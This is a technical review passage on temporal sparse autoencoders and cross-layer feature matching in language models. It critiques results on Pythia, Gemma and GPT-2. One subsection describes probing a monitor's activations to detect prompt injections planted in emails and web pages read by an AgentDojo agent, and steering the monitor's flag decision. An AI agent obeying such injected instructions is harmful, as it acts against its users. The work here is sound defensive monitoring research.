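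The states of slow latents are very smooth because each state is a decaying average. The update multiplies every new reading by $(1-\lambda_j)$, so the state can't jump far. On the smoothness score of Bhalla and colleagues, where lower means smoother, these states get 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, while the full codes of the other dictionaries get 0.13 to 0.15. Before averaging, the codes of the same slow latents get 0.21 and 0.26, which is rougher than ordinary latents. Luo and colleagues report these figures and attribute the smoothness to the averaging.

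Tracking the subject of a text is a harder test. Luo and colleagues joined passages from MMLU questions on different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token. They scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On Gemma-2-2B, the probe reached 0.80 with the slowest 1% of latents (164 of 16,384) and 0.83 with all of them. Choosing latents by their coefficients worked almost as well as choosing them using the subject labels.

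To test whether averaging the codes of an ordinary SAE would be enough, they also kept a trained BatchTopK encoder fixed and added the same memory afterwards. In the table, each version with a memory has a refitted decoder.

| Dictionary (Gemma-2-2B) | Order in which latents enter the probe | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of latents | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no memory | random | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
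| BatchTopK, λ = 0.5 for all | random | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| BatchTopK, λ = 0.9 for all | random | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, λ = 0.99 for all | random | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BatchTopK, λ learned per latent | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | random | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | slowest first | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

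Luo and colleagues' conclusion that no version with an added memory matches the Persistent SAE holds if one wants good reconstruction and a small set of latents that follows the subject, but not if one only wants to know the subject. A plain running average with λ = 0.9 over all the latents of an ordinary SAE reaches 0.91 on that task, clearly better than the Persistent SAE's 0.83, without training a new encoder.

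The advantage at 1% also comes partly from the ordering, since the fixed averages were added to the probe in random order. One could rank the latents of an ordinary SAE by their measured $R_j$, take the top 1% and apply the λ = 0.9 average to them. If the result were close to 0.80, training the memory together with the encoder would matter much less than it appears to.

### Remembering a prompt injection

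An AI agent that reads emails and web pages may come across a malicious instruction planted in one of them, called a prompt injection. The agent may then process hundreds more tokens before it acts. A monitor that detects the injection only while the agent is reading it may detect it too early to help.

Luo and colleagues fed Gemma-2-2B recorded runs of a Llama-3.3-70B agent from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. They trained a probe to detect the injection at the last token of the suspicious text and applied the same probe at points up to 350 tokens later. All the attacks had failed, so obviously malicious behavior by the agent couldn't have given the injection away.

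At the end of the suspicious text, fast latents and ordinary SAEs did best. After that point, their performance fell towards chance, while the slow latents kept a clearer signal.

The memory is unlikely to explain this for most latents, because a latent needs a coefficient of about 0.987 to keep even 1% of a state for 350 tokens. The cosmology latent, at 0.92, would retain about one part in ten trillion. Luo and colleagues allow for a second explanation, that the slow latents fire again later because the model's activations still contain traces of the injection. For latents with coefficients like those they list, this has to be nearly the whole explanation.

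Pooling may also contribute to the advantage, because a slow state averages over several recent tokens while each of the other representations in the test uses only one. Testing an average of raw activations over the last ten or twenty tokens would show how much pooling contributes.

They also built a direction from the slow latents and added it to the monitor's activations at the last token of a question asking whether to flag the run. This pushed the answer towards "yes" more strongly and consistently than directions built from ordinary SAEs did. The monitor's answer therefore responds to these directions, but the experiment doesn't manipulate the memory and has no bearing on what the original agent did.

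### One latent for a window of tokens

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs several activations from one shared code. The paper used activations from different layers, while a temporal crosscoder uses activations from different tokens.

For a window of $w$ tokens, a crosscoder has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix per position:

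$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{w} W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\, x_{t+i} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+i} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)} f + b_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$$

The encoder sums information from the whole window before the activation function determines which latents are active. Each active latent has a single strength for the window and a separate direction that it adds at each position. If four tokens are about volcanoes, an ordinary SAE has to activate its topic latent four times, while a crosscoder latent with the volcano direction at all four positions only has to activate once. Another latent might have a different direction at each position and represent a pattern such as "Wait, that can't be right", in which no single token carries the whole meaning.

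If the training penalty counts active latents per window, firing once cuts the penalty for a lasting topic to a quarter of what it was before. Firing once doesn't reduce the penalty if the penalty instead adds up the size of a latent's contribution at every position.

This design represents timing awkwardly. If the text turns to volcanoes at the third token of the window, the topic latent would wrongly add its direction to the first two tokens too. The dictionary therefore needs a separate latent for each possible start and end point, such as "volcanoes from the third token on". Such a latent's decoder directly shows the timing within the window, but a topic that outlasts the window still appears as a series of separate firings.

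The crosscoder's latents also depend on both the first and second tokens of a window, although the causal mask prevents the model from using the second when it computes activations at the first. If a latent for changing one's mind is active in a window that begins two tokens before "Wait", we can't conclude that the model had already changed course when the window began. Assigning each latent's activation to the last token of its window avoids this mistake.

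*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* develops temporal crosscoders and a set of tests for them called TempBench, which includes two synthetic settings and four real-world ones. (A 2025 paper also called *Crosscoding Through Time* compares a model at different stages of pretraining.) Temporal crosscoders outperformed both ordinary dictionaries and other temporal ones in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real-world ones, more than any other design won.

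The most striking result was on backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. The crosscoders detected it at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. These are relative gains, so the detection rate could have risen from 10% to 14% or from 60% to 84%. Practical use also depends on how often the detector gives false alarms.

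Backtracking is also a favourable case for a dictionary that reads several tokens, because people and models tend to signal it with a phrase. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary SAE whose activations are combined over the same window. If the ordinary SAE did nearly as well, the benefit would come from reading more text at once. A much worse result would suggest that some features exist only as patterns over several tokens and that a token-by-token dictionary splits them up. As with most new benchmarks, the same people designed the tests and the winning method, so results from another group would carry more weight.

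### Averaging a whole turn

A different approach removes the time axis before the dictionary sees anything. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, take all the activations in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on their mean:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

The mean has as many numbers as a single activation, so the SAE needs no changes. They used Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a dictionary of 32,768 latents with about 128 active, and roughly 1.6 million turns from a public collection of chats. They reasoned that averaging mostly removes word-level detail, which differs from token to token, but keeps the topic, tone and purpose, which are present throughout a turn.

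Activations averaged over a turn are quite different from the activations on individual tokens. A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs the averages with a normalised error of 0.097, while an ordinary SAE reconstructs them with an error of 0.355. On individual tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has an error of 1.8, which is worse than the 1.0 it would get by always outputting zero.

For a document of 30,000 tokens, an ordinary SAE with 128 active latents per token produces 3.84 million readings at one layer, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 128. Der and colleagues applied theirs to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average turn in training, and its active latents still represented sensible topics. For a paper on rendering grass in computer graphics, they included latents for 3D graphics, which were not among an ordinary SAE's strongest latents. Der and colleagues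 show results for two documents, which they picked from about 50.

The turn-averaged SAE can also find properties that no single token has. In one example, also hand-picked, an assistant said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. One of the turn-averaged SAE's active latents was for wrong answers to exactly this kind of puzzle. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were for digits and numerical reasoning, and none of them indicated that the answer was wrong.

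Two larger tests gave opposite results. In the first, a language model saw the labels of a turn's active latents and had to pick the right turn from ten. It was right 95% of the time with ordinary latents, selected by their highest reading anywhere in the turn, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. In the second, the model compared the two lists of labels and judged that the turn-averaged list described the turn more completely 88% of the time. This makes sense, since unusual words can help identify a text without summarising it well.

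The second result is not very robust. When Der and colleagues varied the judge and how it gave its answer, the win rate ranged from 49%, about chance, to 83%. A text-similarity measure also favoured the turn-averaged latents, but only slightly, with a score of 0.663 against 0.647 for the best list from an ordinary SAE. The labels may also bias the comparison. A language model wrote the turn-averaged labels after reading whole turns and the ordinary ones from highlighted tokens, so the turn-averaged labels naturally read more like summaries.

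Averaging over a turn removes all information about timing within it. Suppose the signal along some direction over four tokens is 4, 4, 0, 0 in one turn, 4, 0, 4, 0 in another and 2, 2, 2, 2 in a third. The mean is 2 in every case, so a topic that dominates the first half of a turn looks the same as one that recurs or one that is weakly present throughout. Brief events almost disappear, since a signal of 100 on a single token adds about 0.6 to the average of a 170-token turn and 0.003 to that of a 30,000-token document. This kind of dictionary is therefore the wrong one for detecting a short injection hidden in a long email. It also can't give a reading until the turn is over.

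Der and colleagues keep both the token and turn levels in a nested SAE, which trains on individual tokens while half of its latents must also reconstruct the turn's mean. Its errors are close to those of the specialised SAEs, at 0.167 on tokens (0.162 for the ordinary SAE) and 0.116 on means. In principle, one could track the turn-level latents from token to token to see when each rises and falls. However, the labels of the nested SAE's latents did badly in the completeness comparison, winning at most 32% of the time.

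### Does lasting information have to vary smoothly?

The temporal dictionaries make different assumptions about how lasting features behave. Bhalla and colleagues expect meaning to change little from one token to the next. Der and colleagues disagree because, in their experience, latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text rather than on runs of neighbouring tokens. They therefore average over the whole span without requiring smoothness. They give this observation as motivation but report no measurements of it.

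The measurements of firing episodes are on their side. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that latents in Gemma 2 2B fire for less than two tokens at a time on average. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) contains a similar observation for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. There, the strongest latent of an ordinary SAE changed frequently from token to token and showed no coherence over the phases of the model's reasoning. (That is one text, and the strongest latent can change while a weaker one stays on throughout.)

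A latent may fire at scattered positions even though its feature is present throughout, because the signal stays just below the threshold in between. Or the model may write the information at only some tokens. Even when a text's subject stays the same throughout, a transformer doesn't have to store it at every word, because attention can fetch it from wherever it is stored. As examples, Der and colleagues cite findings that the full stop after a sentence contains a summary of it, and that the last token of a name collects the model's information about the person or thing named.

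The Persistent SAE's slow latents are consistent with this. They fire more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast latents fire more on nouns. But the slow latents' scattered firing is weak evidence about the model, because the SAE's design encourages it. A latent with memory can use less of the sparsity budget by firing occasionally and letting its state fill the gaps.

Topics may also last longer than any of the latents that represent them. For each latent, Luo and colleagues found the eight that most often fired within 16 tokens of it. These groups tended to share a topic, such as sport or clinical studies. They then followed one passage with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. A latent's partners were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference was still there up to 256 tokens into the new document. The latent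 itself showed a smaller difference. A subject can therefore continue while the individual latents for it take turns. (This is not evidence of memory, because a new document on the same subject would set off the same latents by itself.)

The average signal is consistent with both views. If $R_j$ is 0.25 at some lag, every token may have a quarter of the original signal, or a quarter of the tokens may have all of it and the rest none. In a histogram of the individual projections between two firings, a single hump above the baseline would support the smooth view, and two separate humps would support the scattered one. The pattern probably differs between features, so a dictionary that assumes the same pattern for a whole group of latents will misrepresent some of them.

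*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs for chunks of text. It argues that a T-SAE changes how the codes of neighbouring tokens relate to each other but still learns to reconstruct individual token states, as an ordinary SAE does, and that this favours surface detail. The same applies to Persistent SAEs and, within each window, to temporal crosscoders. Of the five methods here, only turn-averaged SAEs don't have to reconstruct each token, but they lose all information about timing.

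### The five methods compared

Luo and colleagues trained three of the methods under matched conditions, each with 16,384 latents and about 500 million tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 91% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 62% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 93% and 73% for the Persistent SAE. Temporal Feature Analysis was also 15 to 43 times the size of an ordinary SAE. Its attention layer works on codes of 16,384 numbers and has about 1.07 billion parameters, as many as four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. The Persistent SAE adds one number per latent, about 16,000 in all.

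The difference in size is clear, but the difference in accuracy may be open to dispute. Lubana and colleagues found that their method matched a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma after they trained it on twice as much data. Luo and colleagues also used TopK, which had made training unstable in the original work.

T-SAEs came closer, at 92% and 70%, but their two groups of latents separated less well than in the original work. On Pythia, the high-level latents had a smoothness score of 0.18 and the low-level ones 0.11, the reverse of what Bhalla and colleagues reported. On Gemma the order was as expected. The two groups also didn't differ clearly in $R_j$. So reserving latents for slow information doesn't guarantee that they will hold it, although a test by researchers who developed a competing method doesn't settle the question.

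| Method | Input | Assumption about time | Added parameters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | One activation (pairs of neighbours in training) | High-level information is nearly the same at adjacent tokens | None | Someone has to fix the number of slow latents in advance, and they may not turn out slow |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | The current activation and all earlier ones | Lasting information can be predicted from context | About 1.07 billion at 16,384 latents | No single latent shows how long a topic lasts, because the predictable code is dense |
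| Persistent SAE | The current activation and a running state | Each latent fades at its own fixed rate | One per latent | The state is smooth by construction and blurs the start and end of a feature |
| Temporal crosscoder | A window of tokens | Features are patterns of fixed length | One more encoder and decoder for each extra token in the window | Latents depend on later tokens, and the same event may need a latent for each position |
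| Turn-averaged SAE | The mean activation of a span | What matters about a span is present in its average | None | All timing within the span is lost, and brief events nearly vanish |

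## Matching features from one layer to the next

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer, and the order of the latents in each one is arbitrary, so latent 500 at layer 4 has no connection with latent 500 at layer 5. In the volcano example, we followed the topic latent through three layers by assuming that it had already been matched. To measure how many layers a feature lasts, one first has to decide which latent in the next layer's dictionary, if any, counts as the same feature. Different matching rules give very different answers, even for the same dictionaries.

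### Comparing two latents

One approach is to run text through the model and compare when two latents fire. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used four such measures in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. For the last three in the table, they counted a latent as firing only if it reached 20% of its own maximum strength. The example values are for an invented case in which a latent for volcanoes fires on 100 tokens at one layer, and at the next layer a latent for Icelandic volcanoes fires on 40 of those tokens and no others.

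| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely the strengths of the two latents rise and fall together over all tokens | about 0.63 |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens on which both fire, divided by tokens on which at least one fires | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency | How often the later latent fires when the earlier one does | 0.40 |
| Necessity | How often the earlier latent fires when the later one does | 1.00 |

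Necessity and sufficiency are asymmetric, so together they can show that one latent is a special case of another, while correlation and Jaccard similarity only show that the match is imperfect. For rare latents that fire at a constant strength, the correlation is roughly the square root of necessity times sufficiency, so a correlation of at least 0.95 requires a product of at least about 0.90. If the later latent fires only on a subset of the earlier one's tokens, it must fire on at least about 90% of them to reach that correlation.

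The other approach compares decoder directions by cosine similarity, without using the text. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a feature that passes through unchanged should keep roughly the same direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives some support for using cosine similarity to compare meaning. Pairs of latents with higher cosine similarity had more similar automatic labels on average. However, the 95,206 pairs came from within individual dictionaries, not from different layers.

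Cosine similarity takes much less computation, but it can miss a feature whose direction changes with depth. Balcells and colleagues dropped it after unpromising early results, partly for this reason. Cosine similarity also doesn't account for the latents' thresholds, so it can match two latents that rarely fire together.

### Most latents in GPT-2 small have no close successor

Balcells and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, using public dictionaries with 24,576 latents per layer. They ran 10 million tokens from the Pile through the model and compared each latent with every latent at the next layer, about 6 billion pairs in all.

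One of the long chains they found contains six latents related to panic, one in each of the first six layers. Each has a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with a latent at the next layer. The automatic labels vary along the chain, from "terms related to panic and anxiety" to "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis".

These labels make the chain look more like a developing concept than it probably is. The dictionaries take the activation at the input of each layer, so the first one receives only the embedding of a token and its position. The first latent can't respond to an anxious context, because the model hasn't yet used any context. The correlations are high enough that the later latents probably also detect mainly the word "panic". Balcells and colleagues found other pairs whose labels disagreed although the latents responded to the same text. For example, GPT-3.5 labelled a latent "words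 related to padding or cushioning" when it just fired on "pad" and "pads".

Other latents look like combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two latents in the previous layer, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate. Two latents for present states or actions each have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 with a later latent for the word "currently", a pattern that resembles an OR gate.

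Each measure tests only one of the two conditions that define its gate. High necessity means that the Estonia latent almost never fires unless both earlier latents do, but an AND gate must also fire whenever both of them do. In the OR case, the later latent might also fire when neither of the earlier ones does. The recorded activity would be enough to check the other condition for each gate.

To estimate how often latents persist from one layer to the next, Balcells and colleagues sorted them into three groups. A latent is passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer is at least 0.95. It disappears if it has no such match at the next layer, and a latent appears if it has no such match at the previous layer. By this rule, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that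 the early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops.

An experimenter set the correlation threshold of 0.95 by hand. They looked at random pairs of latents near a given correlation, judged from the labels whether the two meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down accordingly. The threshold is meant to separate equivalent latents from similar ones, so many of the latents that "disappear" may have a similar latent at the next layer. Some become more specialised. In one group of related latents, a latent at layer 2 detects "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a latent at layer 4 detects it only in court cases.

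The count also lacks a baseline for how much two dictionaries trained on the same layer differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of the same width that differ in how many latents can be active. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, only 50–76% of the latents in one have a match in the other. Changing the random seed also changes many latents, so some of the turnover in GPT-2 small must come from the dictionaries. Comparing two dictionaries from the same layer, with the same correlation threshold, would show how much.

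### Is a vanished latent still in the activation?

If a feature is still present at the next layer but no latent there represents it, it should show up in the next dictionary's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues tested this by projecting the next layer's error onto the decoder directions of latents that had disappeared. If the features were still there, the projection should have been larger on tokens where the old latent fired more strongly.

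They saw no evidence of this and concluded that the features probably no longer exist downstream, "possibly because they split or merge with other features". If a feature merged with others, its information may still be present downstream. The test can't detect that information if the next dictionary reconstructs it with other latents, because it then isn't in the error. The test would also miss a feature whose direction had changed.

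Merged features are probably common among the latents that Balcells and colleagues tested. In this experiment, they counted a latent as having disappeared if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent at the next layer. Suppose an Estonia latent fires on 10 tokens, and a broader Baltic latent at the next layer fires on those 10 and 90 others. The necessity is only 0.1, so the Estonia latent may count as having disappeared, even though the Baltic latent fires every time it does.

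Projecting the whole next-layer activation onto the old direction would be a more direct test. Luo and colleagues did the equivalent across tokens. If the signal were still there, the dictionary would merely have divided the activation up differently.

In a second experiment, Balcells and colleagues tested whether matched latents affect each other. They set one latent to zero and measured the change in the activity of a latent at the next layer. Across pairs sampled from the whole range of similarity values, more similar pairs tended to have larger effects, though Jaccard similarity predicted the effects least well. This links correlation to causation only loosely. Removing a single latent can also have no effect because another latent provides the same information.

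### One-to-one matching in Gemma 2

Another early study gave a more stable picture. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treated the dictionaries of two layers as the same set of latents in a different order. They looked for the reordering, or permutation, $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between matched decoder directions:

$$\sum_i \big\|d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)}\big\|^2$$

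Here $d_i^{(A)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer $A$. This is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products between paired directions, because the squared lengths in the expansion add up to the same total under every permutation. The full method also uses the encoder weights and biases, but the decoder alone worked about equally well.

Activations grow longer with depth, while decoder directions have similar lengths at every layer. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the JumpReLU thresholds grow with depth too, so they used them to rescale the latents, a step they call parameter folding. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 3, a strength of 6 and a decoder direction of length 1. Folding divides the threshold and the strength by 3 and multiplies the direction by 3. The latent's contribution to the reconstruction still has length 6, but the length of its decoder vector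 now reflects how strongly it typically fires.

They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer, and asked GPT-4o mini to compare the labels of matched latents on a scale from 1 (different) to 3 (the same). Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but the number began to rise after layer 10. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually with distance but remained substantial for about five layers.

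Balagansky and colleagues think matching fails in the early layers mainly because of the dictionaries. The average number of active latents falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4, while most later layers have between 70 and 83. Matching improved when they chose early dictionaries with more similar averages. A sudden change in sparsity between two dictionaries can therefore be mistaken for a change in the model.

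They also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the activation at one layer, moved each latent's strength to its partner and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From about layer 10 on, the model's predictions became only slightly worse. But in the later layers, reconstructing the activation with its own layer's dictionary and passing that on worked about as well, and in the early layers it worked better. The experiment therefore mostly shows that one late layer changes the activation little, not that the matched latents capture the change.

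The main weakness of a permutation is that it gives every latent a partner. If latents for "volcano" and "eruption" merge into one in the next layer, only one of them can be matched to it, and the other is paired with some leftover latent. A permutation therefore can't be used to count the latents that appear or disappear unless we limit how far apart partners may be. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to one. Even agreement between two versions of the matching is limited evidence of a good match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can give many latents the same partners, while far fewer of those pairs are strongly aligned.

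### How the rule changes the answer

If each layer kept a random half of its latents, only about 3% would remain after five layers. This is compatible with similarity that lasts for five layers because the studies counted different things. Two latents about particle physics can get the same rating from GPT-4o mini even if they fire on different words, and their correlation may then be far below 0.95. The studies also used different models and dictionaries.

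A later study removes the last of these differences. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, used the same GPT-2 small dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues but counted a match whenever the cosine similarity reached 0.3. They used the same threshold for Gemma-2-2B.

| Study | Model | Rule for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Correlation of at least 0.95 | More than half appear or disappear at each layer, 80% in late layers |
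| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 87% unmatched from the first dictionary to the second, 16% at the next step, 30–40% later |
| Cho and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Cosine of at least 0.3 | 83% unmatched at the first step, 52% at the second, under 5% in later layers |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Best permutation, with labels compared afterwards | Almost no pairs with the same meaning early on; after layer 10, similarity lasts about five layers |

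In GPT-2 small, the depth at which features change most depends on the matching rule. Matching by cosine similarity shows the most turnover at the first step, where the model starts to combine the token with its context, while matching by correlation shows the most near the end. A late latent may keep roughly the same direction but fire on a somewhat different set of tokens, so it would match by cosine similarity but not by correlation.

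A cosine of 0.3 is a lenient threshold. Cho and colleagues justify it as three times the average for random pairs, but each latent is matched to the best of 24,576 candidates, and the best would be well above that average even by chance. Some of the matches in late layers are therefore probably accidental. They also found that latents for single words persist more strongly across layers than other latents, so a long chain for "panic" may not be typical.

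It is also unclear how well decoder directions can match features between distant layers. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that they work well only between neighbouring layers, because each dictionary learned to reconstruct a different distribution of activations. A latent can instead be followed through a chain of one-layer matches, but errors accumulate. Balagansky and colleagues found that chaining worked for nearby layers and then got worse, while matching two distant layers directly still gave good results.

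Cao and colleagues represent each latent by the tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by how strongly it fires. To compare latents from two layers, they take the model's activations for both sets of tokens at a single layer and compute the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set into the other (the Wasserstein distance). Two latents that fire on different passages about volcanoes have a Jaccard similarity of zero, but their distance can still be small because the contexts are alike. They report better matches with this distance than with decoder directions or a language model's judgement. However, two latents that respond to different properties of the same tokens would have a distance near zero. The method also ignores weak firings, which matter for timing.

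### Tracing a latent back to its source

A match with the previous layer doesn't show how a new latent arose. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore worked backwards from each residual-stream latent in Gemma 2 2B and compared it with three dictionaries, one for the previous layer's residual stream, one for the same layer's MLP output and one for its attention output. They took the latent with the highest cosine similarity from each dictionary. Several latents can share a predecessor, so a latent can be matched with its best candidate even if another latent already has been.

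| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature passed through unchanged |
| High | High | The MLP or attention processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The MLP or attention created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity can't explain it |

Linking these matches across all layers gives a flow graph. One example traces a latent for particle physics backward and forward from layer 24. Its ancestor at layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurement, but only 0.30 with a latent for dark matter at layer 6. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added the theme of measurement to an existing feature, but these numbers are equally consistent with the MLP creating a new one. The values that count as high or low also differ from layer to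 layer.

The same graph also probably continues too far back. At layer 0, its latent has the label "elements that indicate neglect or care in familial relationships", which has nothing to do with physics. There is always a best match, even if it is a poor one, so a chain without a cut-off never ends before the first layer. Even a chain of good matches can drift. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26°, so four such steps can lead to an unrelated direction if they all turn the same way. For steering, Laptev and colleagues cut their graphs where the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5.

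They tested the matches on web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code by checking which of a latent's three predecessors were active at the same token. The latents' origins were mostly unclear in the first six layers. From about layer 16 on, more latents came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. This is consistent with late layers creating fewer new features, as in Cho and colleagues' cosine results for Gemma.

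However, the largest group overall had no active predecessor, and the same latent could fall into different groups on different tokens. Attention rarely appeared as a source in Gemma but often did in Llama-3.1-8B. Laptev and colleagues suspect that the attention dictionaries they trained for Gemma weren't good enough, so origins that depend on the quality of one dictionary are tentative.

Next they tested whether predecessors matter causally. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed an active predecessor's contribution at one token, let the model continue and checked whether the target latent switched off. Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine similarity switched off the target much more often than removing a random one from the top five. If a target had several active predecessors, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. The test excluded latents without an active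 predecessor, which are the largest group, so the success rate doesn't apply to them.

Some of this success follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Anything removed from a layer's input is also missing from its output, unless the layer adds it back. If the predecessor and target latents have nearly the same direction, removing the predecessor takes away most of the target's input even if the layer does no relevant computation. The test is therefore good evidence that the two latents share a signal, but weaker evidence of how a component builds a new feature. Laptev and colleagues add that attention may also bring in a cause from another token.

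Flow graphs were useful for steering. Laptev and colleagues had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics and tried to keep scientific concepts out of the text. Suppressing related latents at several layers balanced topic removal and coherence better than suppressing only the ten latents they had started with, and it was less sensitive to the strength of the intervention. Promoting topics at several layers usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. These tests used one prompt for suppression and one for promotion, and the multi-layer method changed more latents. A comparison with equally many latents on the same topic, chosen without a flow graph, would show whether the matching itself helped.

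### Features made from two others

Both cosine and correlation compare latents in pairs. Sometimes, though, a layer may produce a feature only when two others are present, and neither of them need resemble the result. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for such cases in the form of triples:

$$s_k + u_j \rightarrow t_\ell$$

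The state latent $s_k$ is in the residual stream before a layer, the update latent $u_j$ is in the output of that layer's MLP, and the target latent $t_\ell$ is in the residual stream after the layer. The main experiment covers layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M and uses three TopK dictionaries trained for it, each with 33,024 latents and 100 active at a time.

To find candidate triples, they ran 20 million tokens through the model and kept the 64 strongest latents per token in each dictionary. They estimated the MLP's effect on each target by encoding the residual stream with and without the MLP's output. At every token, they kept only the triples with the largest product of state strength, update strength and change in the target. This left 199 million triples, and 262,735 after they removed those that occurred too rarely.

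They ranked these by an interaction score, which measures whether the state and the update together go with a stronger target than their separate effects would suggest. Writing $z$ for the strength of the target, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z \mid s_k, u_j] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid s_k] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u_j] + \mathbb{E}[z]}{\text{std}(z) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a target for volcanic eruptions has an average strength of 0.5 over all tokens. It averages 1.0 when a volcano latent is active in the state, 1.5 when an eruption latent is active in the update and 6.0 when both are active. With a standard deviation of 2, the score is (6.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 2. If the two effects merely added up, the target would average 2.0 when both were active, and the score would be zero. (These numbers are invented.)

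The score is only a correlation, so Droste and colleagues tested every remaining triple by ablation. On tokens where both the state and the update latent were active, they removed the update latent's contribution from the MLP's output and encoded the result again. They called an effect strong if the target rose or fell by at least two of its standard deviations, which happened in 38,125 triples (14.5%).

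In 88.0% of these strong triples, the target's cosine similarity with both the state latent and the update latent was below 0.7. Even with a threshold of 0.4, matching by cosine would have missed 62.1% of the strong triples. But a strong effect was much more likely when the cosine was high. Of the 3,211 triples in which update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

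In a smaller experiment, removing the state latent had a strong effect on the update latent in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. The MLP's output thus often depends on what is already in the residual stream, which supports looking at combinations of latents.

The 88% is a share of triples, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the latents at layer 8 have no counterpart at layer 7. A target can have a near-identical predecessor in the residual stream and still take part in many triples with other states. If one update latent affects one target in the presence of fifty different states, that connection can count fifty times. Counting each update-target pair only once could change the percentage considerably.

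A "strong" effect may also be smaller than it sounds, because a latent that is zero on nearly all tokens has a small standard deviation over all tokens. In these dictionaries, an average latent fires on about 0.3% of tokens. If it always fired at the same strength, switching it off completely would be a change of about 18 standard deviations, and a change of two standard deviations would be only 11% of its strength. Requiring the target to lose at least half its strength would be a stricter test.

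The ablation also tests a different geometric relation from the one used as a baseline. Removing an update latent changes the target's pre-activation by the update's strength times the dot product of its *decoder* direction with the target's *encoder* direction. Whether the target stays on then depends on the TopK rule. Droste and colleagues' baseline compared two decoder directions, which can give a quite different value. Comparing the update's decoder with the target's encoder would also require no text, and Laptev and colleagues describe earlier work that did this with transcoders. The result is strong evidence against using decoder cosine to find what an MLP changes, but weaker evidence against matching by weights in general.

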